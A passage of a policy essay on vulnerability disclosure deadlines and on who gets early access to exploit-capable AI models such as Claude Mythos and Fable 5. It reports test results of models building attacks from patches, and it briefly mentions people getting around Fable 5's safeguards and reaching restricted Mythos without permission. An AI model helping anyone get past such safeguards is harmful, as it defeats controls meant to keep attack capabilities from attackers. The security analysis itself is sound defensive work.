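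A single average rate also hides large differences between flaws. In one version of AISLE's experiment, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Before sending a report, a finder such as Anthropic could run a few cheap models over the project without telling them where to look, and use the results to set the deadline. If any model finds the flaw, attackers can probably find it too, and a short window makes sense. If they all miss it, a maintainer who asks for more time has a stronger case. Such a test would cost very little and would be a better guide to the risk of rediscovery than severity is.

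### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) argued that vendors left to themselves will fix flaws later than is best for society, because customers bear much of the cost of delay. A deadline can correct this. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day.

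That effect is large, but the data came from the early 2000s, and it began only once attackers could also read about the flaw. A finder who sets a deadline hopes that the threat of publication will work as well as publication.

Project Zero's record partly supports that hope. In 2022 the team reported that vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 days three years earlier. But vendors had the same 90-day deadline throughout, so a shorter deadline cannot explain the improvement.

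Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of 1,417 advisories from ZDI, which has a 120-day deadline, and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Many vendors seem to use most of the time they get, which is the best evidence that a shorter deadline would make some of them faster. It is not proof, since ZDI and Project Zero report flaws in different products. In the most recent quarter, ZDI's median rose to 148 days. That figure is based on only 28 fixed cases, but it may be an early sign that vendors are struggling with the number of reports.

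Open-source projects vary much more. The review compares how many reports from several programmes led to a fix.

| Source of the reports | Reports | Fixed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, which projects build into their own testing | 23,907 | 71% | Within 90 days, study of 2021 |
| syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel | 8,387 | 26% | Within 90 days, 2019–2023 |
| Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 94% | By October 2026 |
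| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% | By November 2026 |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% | By November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% | By November 2026 |

The last four rows include reports that maintainers had only just received, so they do not show how many flaws would remain unfixed on day 90. The programmes also differ in the quality and seriousness of their reports. Even so, a few dozen carefully chosen reports clearly fare much better than thousands sent in bulk.

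Reports from syzbot normally become public immediately, which is the shortest possible disclosure window, yet kernel developers fixed only about a quarter of the bugs within 90 days. Many of those bugs are minor, and developers may have sensibly ignored them. But if immediate publication does not get a bug fixed, a threat to publish on day 30 is unlikely to do so.

Deadlines work on people who could fix a flaw sooner but have put other work first. Apple and Microsoft can reassign engineers as a deadline approaches, but a volunteer with forty open reports and a full-time job has no one to take over the work. Shorter deadlines therefore have a fair chance of protecting the customers of large vendors. For small projects that receive many reports, the share of late fixes could easily exceed every limit in the model.

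Speed can also lower the quality of repairs. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 per cent of which failed to remove the flaw completely. Most of those fixes were made when deadlines were longer. If haste raises the failure rate, some flaws that maintainers appear to fix by day 30 will still be open.

### From patch to attack

AI has made working backwards from a fix to an attack much faster, at least in tests. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to attack 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the changed code but not the advisory, the original report or the maintainers' test. It produced a crash that confirmed the flaw in 14 cases, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then built eight working attacks in about 12 hours, the first in just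 under an hour.

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so fixes often appear in its source code before users can install them. For the flaws in this test, the median wait was 19 days. Mythos Preview would have had its first attack ready 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed version. The researchers tested the engine by itself, but an attacker would also have to get past the rest of Firefox's defences.

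Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still built attacks that took full control of the computer for eight of 21 flaws, at an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

Attackers can turn published fixes into working attacks without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did this for six Firefox releases before users could get the updates.

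Real attackers have been slower to change. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports mixed figures. The median time from a CVE record to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent, and about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days, much as in earlier periods. CyberScoop notes that none of the major bug-finding models was running for the whole half-year.

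Lbath and colleagues studied a later and narrower set of attacks. For flaws that CISA added to its list of known attacks within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or the catalogues may miss attacks that use it. Either way, the tests show what attackers could do with a patch today, and it would be reckless to assume they won't learn how.

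This weakens the case for holding back technical details after a fix. Google has stopped doing so, while Anthropic will still wait 30 days. Mozilla has ordinarily kept detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. Anthropic's own experiment supports Google's view better than Anthropic's, because Mythos Preview built eight attacks in half a day without the details. But it failed on the other ten Firefox flaws, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 built only one attack. Details would still help an attacker with a weaker model or a harder flaw. A 30-day delay therefore gives users some protection for now, but it leaves defenders to work out for themselves what to look for.

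As Bagnall argues in defence of coordination, faster attacks also make it more important for everyone to release a fix on the same day. If Samba publishes a repair on Monday and a Linux distributor ships it on Friday, an attacker has four days to use it against that distributor's users. A few days of secrecy after the fix is ready can close this gap, and a finder should not let a deadline expire in that time.

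For most users, the patch gap matters more than the disclosure window. In the model, with a 50 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery, attackers know about a flaw fixed on day 60 for an average of about three days before the fix. Once the fix is released, they can work out the flaw within hours, and users remain exposed until they update. Lbath and colleagues cite older research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, which found that half were still unpatched after 27 days with silent automatic updates and after 41 days with manual updates. A shorter disclosure window starts this period earlier but does not shorten it. Vendors would protect users more by getting updates installed a week sooner than by cutting the window by 30 days, even if every maintainer met the new deadline.

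### The data that would settle it

Anthropic's switch to a 30-day window in January could help show whether shorter deadlines lead to faster fixes. Because the new window will not apply to reports already in progress, Anthropic could compare serious flaws reported just before the change with those reported just after. It should measure the share that maintainers fix by day 30, 60 and 90, keeping unfixed flaws in the total. To keep the comparison fair, it should not rush difficult reports out in December or hold them back until January. If maintainers fix a much larger share by day 30, the shorter window is working, but if the share hardly changes, Anthropic will mainly have published more unfixed flaws.

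To measure how often flaws are rediscovered, large projects such as curl and the Linux kernel could record the date of every independent report of the same flaw. They would need to allow for quick repairs, because nobody can keep reporting a flaw for 90 days if the maintainer fixes it in five. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could add the dates on which their models found each flaw, which would also reveal rediscoveries that nobody reported to a maintainer.

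The model's most pessimistic assumption is that every attacker knows about a flaw once a finder has published it. Google could test this by counting how many of the 60 flaws that Project Zero published before they were fixed, between 2015 and 2025, were used by attackers before a fix arrived. If attackers used only two or three, short deadlines are much safer than the model implies.

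## Who learns of the flaws first

A disclosure deadline determines when the public hears about a flaw, but the finder always knows first, followed by the maintainer. If the finder lets other companies use its model, they can discover flaws themselves and protect their own systems before anyone else hears of the flaws.

Suppose a bank uses a restricted AI model to scan nginx, the web server it runs, and finds a serious flaw. It can switch off the vulnerable feature that afternoon and then tell nginx's maintainers. A rival bank that runs nginx but cannot use the model stays exposed until the maintainers release a fix. A company that controls access to the strongest model therefore helps decide who is protected first. In spring 2026 that company was mainly Anthropic, which has customers, investors and rivals.

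### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic began sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders on 7 April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing. It named eleven outside partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could scan open-source code as well as their own, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost.

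Access changed often over the next six months.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, which blocks much security work, and Anthropic offers Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US government order |
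| 26 June | The government lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security |
| September | The EU agency ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply to use Mythos 5.1 |

The Linux Foundation was the only one of the eleven that mainly represents open-source projects. Its *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented the programme as help for maintainers who had never been under more stress. But the foundation's backing did not guarantee that maintainers could use the model. Daniel Stenberg of curl signed a contract but never got access.

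The NSA, which sometimes wants flaws to stay open, had access to the model about two months before CISA, the main civilian defender. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was among the unnamed members, although the Defense Department, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that CISA did not have the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil there had caused the delay. The agency got full access around 10 June, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*.

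By June, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos. According to Small Wars Journal's 2026 summary of a *Financial Times* report, nobody had confirmed whether the agency was using the model for attacks.

Anthropic had wanted to add members earlier. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that officials objected in late April to a plan to admit about 70 more organisations. The officials reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. "Compute is not a constraint," a company spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A month later, after consulting the government, Anthropic announced an expansion twice as large.

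Anthropic's June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), came close to stating a selection rule. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also added power, water and healthcare companies, which it had largely left out in April. Choosing by the number of people at risk is reasonable, but it leaves out a small hospital whose failure would be a disaster for one town.

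Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A few identified themselves, including Samsung, the login company Okta and the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, CPO Magazine reported. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* passes on a list of countries that includes Canada, Germany, India and Japan, all friendly to the United States.

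### How Washington came to share the choice

By the spring of 2026 the US government was influencing Anthropic's choice of members. According to *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations to review. Soon after the June expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom over alleged ties to China, and the company did so immediately. SK Telecom denied the allegations. The carrier had only seven employees in China, though its parent group has large interests there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

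On 12 June the government went much further and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. When the government partly relented two weeks later, it approved only American organisations for Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

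ENISA waited longest for access to Anthropic's model. Thirty members of the European Parliament called in May for the agency to get access, and in June the Financial Times reported that it had done so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Anthropic had only agreed in principle. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* dates the start of testing to September, five months after Anthropic announced the model. Even then, according to Techzine, ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had given ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

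### When everyone else caught up

Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. If a user asked about certain security topics, a weaker model answered instead. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask it to find all the security bugs. Glasswing members therefore kept much of their advantage after the public release.

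OpenAI used a similar system, giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that in late June OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had approved.

By the end of September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's own researchers considered comparable to Mythos Preview. On 6 October Anthropic opened its restricted models to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

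| Level | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Checking whether flaws are real, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking with permission | Building attack tools and simulating attackers |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software | The most dangerous techniques, after a joint review with the US government |

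Maintainers who can prove their identity no longer need an invitation to Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on requests within two days. People outside the programme can still use Claude to look for flaws in their own source code, but the safeguards may interrupt them when they try to confirm that an attack works, which is often the slowest part of triage. Glasswing members moved to the highest access level without a new review for current models.

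### The secrecy terms and the congressman's letter

For the first five weeks, Glasswing members also had to keep what they found within the programme. Critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, took up the complaint in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gottheimer wanted a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos to be free to warn smaller ones that relied on similar software, and he asked OpenAI to give members of its own programme the same freedom.

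Gottheimer sent and published the letter on Monday 18 May. The same day, Anthropic announced that members could share their findings. *RELEASE* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, praised the company for "taking action after addressing his concerns". But *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that Anthropic had started telling members about the change the week before. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* gives the same order of events. Unless Gottheimer's office had already raised the matter privately, the letter cannot have caused the change, though it may have hastened the public announcement.

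Anthropic said that members had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. It also said that it had adapted the terms "as the program has matured" and that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). It is plausible that members asked for confidentiality, since few companies want to reveal that they know of hundreds of unfixed flaws. The lack of a separate NDA matters little, because a secrecy clause in a general contract is just as binding.

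Outside pressure and competition probably contributed to the change of terms in May, which the programme's maturity does not explain. Quartz mentions pressure from lawmakers and others. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* adds that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering their own models to organisations that Anthropic had left out, including European banks. The public record does not show how much each factor mattered.

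Under the new terms, members may share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow the usual disclosure practices. Members should have been allowed to share findings with maintainers from the start, because maintainers have to fix the flaws.

Members may also choose to share nothing. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, so smaller banks depended heavily on its goodwill, although Quartz reported that banks with access were passing findings on. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* objected that a few dozen organisations would still see everything first. Requiring members to tell the maintainer promptly would have helped everyone else more than allowing them to warn other companies. A small bank that learns of a flaw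 in a supplier's product can sometimes work around it, but usually only the supplier can repair it.

### What the finder stands to gain

A finder often uses the code it searches. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, when the company finds a flaw in someone else's software, a member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI also uses that software and, if so, brings in the staff responsible. OpenAI does not specify whether this happens before or after it tells the maintainer.

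The check is sensible because OpenAI holds the private conversations of a huge number of people, and it would be careless to leave its servers open to a flaw it knew about. But OpenAI can protect itself while competitors that run the same library don't know about the flaw. Once its systems are safe, it also has less reason to report the flaw quickly, and its policy sets no deadline for doing so.

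Anthropic sells the same ability to find flaws that it gives away. When a Glasswing member's credits run out, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $125 per million that it writes. Claude Security customers pay to scan their code with Mythos 5, and Anthropic is working with other security companies to build the model into their products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

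A company in this position could be tempted to warn a paying customer about a flaw in a library before telling the library's maintainer. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done so, but the public record would not show it if it had. Access can also affect competition between members and companies outside the programme. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a rival without Mythos had to compete with them using weaker models.

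Some members are also investors in Anthropic. Amazon has put in about $13 billion, and Samsung and the chip maker SK hynix joined a funding round and received Mythos in the June expansion. All three would probably have qualified anyway, because so many people depend on their products. Amazon's investment also did not stop it from telling the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the order that took Anthropic's best models offline.

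Finding a large number of flaws is good publicity, and Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public within weeks of announcing the programme's count of more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders could check very little of that count. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched at the April launch, so the company could not safely publish the details. To its credit, Anthropic reported the low number of patches in the same update as the large number of discoveries. But a finder that attracts customers by publicising how many flaws it finds has a reason to put more effort into finding them than into getting them fixed.

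### Why a head start can be fair

A head start helps the public most when it goes to somebody who can fix the software for everyone. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview on Firefox, its repairs reached every user who installed the update. Apple, Google and Microsoft can do the same for their own products. This is a good reason to admit them to Glasswing before a bank, whose repairs to its own systems mainly protect its own customers.

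An open release of Mythos in April would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Computing's account of Cloudflare's tests supports Anthropic's caution. Other leading models found some of the same bugs but, unlike Mythos, failed to combine several minor ones into a working attack.

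However, Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos despite the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. In June, about 100 security professionals signed a letter calling such models "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic objected to the government's order partly by arguing that other public models could find the flaws in the demonstration it had seen. This suggested that the gap was narrowing, although the flaws were too minor to show that every model could match Mythos.

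The case for restricting Mythos Preview was therefore strong in April and much weaker once anyone could download GLM-5.3. It becomes strong again whenever a company builds a model well ahead of the open ones. Each time Anthropic restricts a model, it could announce that it will relax the limits once a comparable open model appears.

Anthropic also shares some of the model's benefit without sharing the model itself. It argued in August that most of the danger comes from letting people give a model their own instructions. A Claude Security customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. More defenders can safely use such a service, though they have to pay for it.

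### Ways to share the advantage more fairly

Anthropic already publishes some of its selection criteria. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, such as the risk that a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military or intelligence customers, even though the NSA was among the first members. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic could publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses by country, sector and size. These figures would show whether small organisations are getting in, and they would not identify members that fear attack.

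Telling every user about an unfixed flaw at the same moment would amount to publishing it, even if that sounds fairest. A narrower rule would work better, under which a finder may not alert its own engineers, customers or investors to a serious flaw in someone else's code until it has told the maintainer. OpenAI could add this to its policy in one sentence. It could still protect its own servers quickly, because it could tell the maintainer and then its own engineers within the hour, but it could no longer protect itself first and delay the report.

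A finder could also separate the people who look for flaws from the people who sell security products. Investment banks do something similar to stop their sales staff from influencing the analysts who rate companies. If Anthropic did this, its sales staff would have no access to unreported flaws and no say in which projects to scan. This would be cheap, but the same chief executive would still be in charge of both teams. An outside auditor would have to check who had opened which files.

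The most ambitious remedy is to have a neutral body decide who gets access. Anthropic suggested in April that "an independent, third-party body" might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Instead, the US government became the outside reviewer for the highest level of access. Its officials know a lot about foreign spies, but they cannot be neutral between an American hospital and a Korean phone company. Chatham House warns that shutting out allies weakens the co-operation countries would need in a shared crisis.

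According to MeriTalk, American lawmakers have asked for a voluntary system to give vetted defenders early access, and for a review of legal obstacles, including antitrust law. Antitrust is a real concern because rival AI companies that jointly decided who could buy their best models might look like a cartel.

A neutral body could not overrule American export controls, and it would struggle to vet the hundreds of thousands of organisations and people that Anthropic expects to need such tools. It could more easily give free scans to those who would never get access to the tools themselves, such as a company that supplies software to rural hospitals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each donate a fixed amount of computing and reviewers' time, and open-source foundations and hospital associations from several countries could choose who benefits. Recipients would get only the findings and proposed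 fixes, so the body could choose them by need, without asking whether they could guard a dangerous model.
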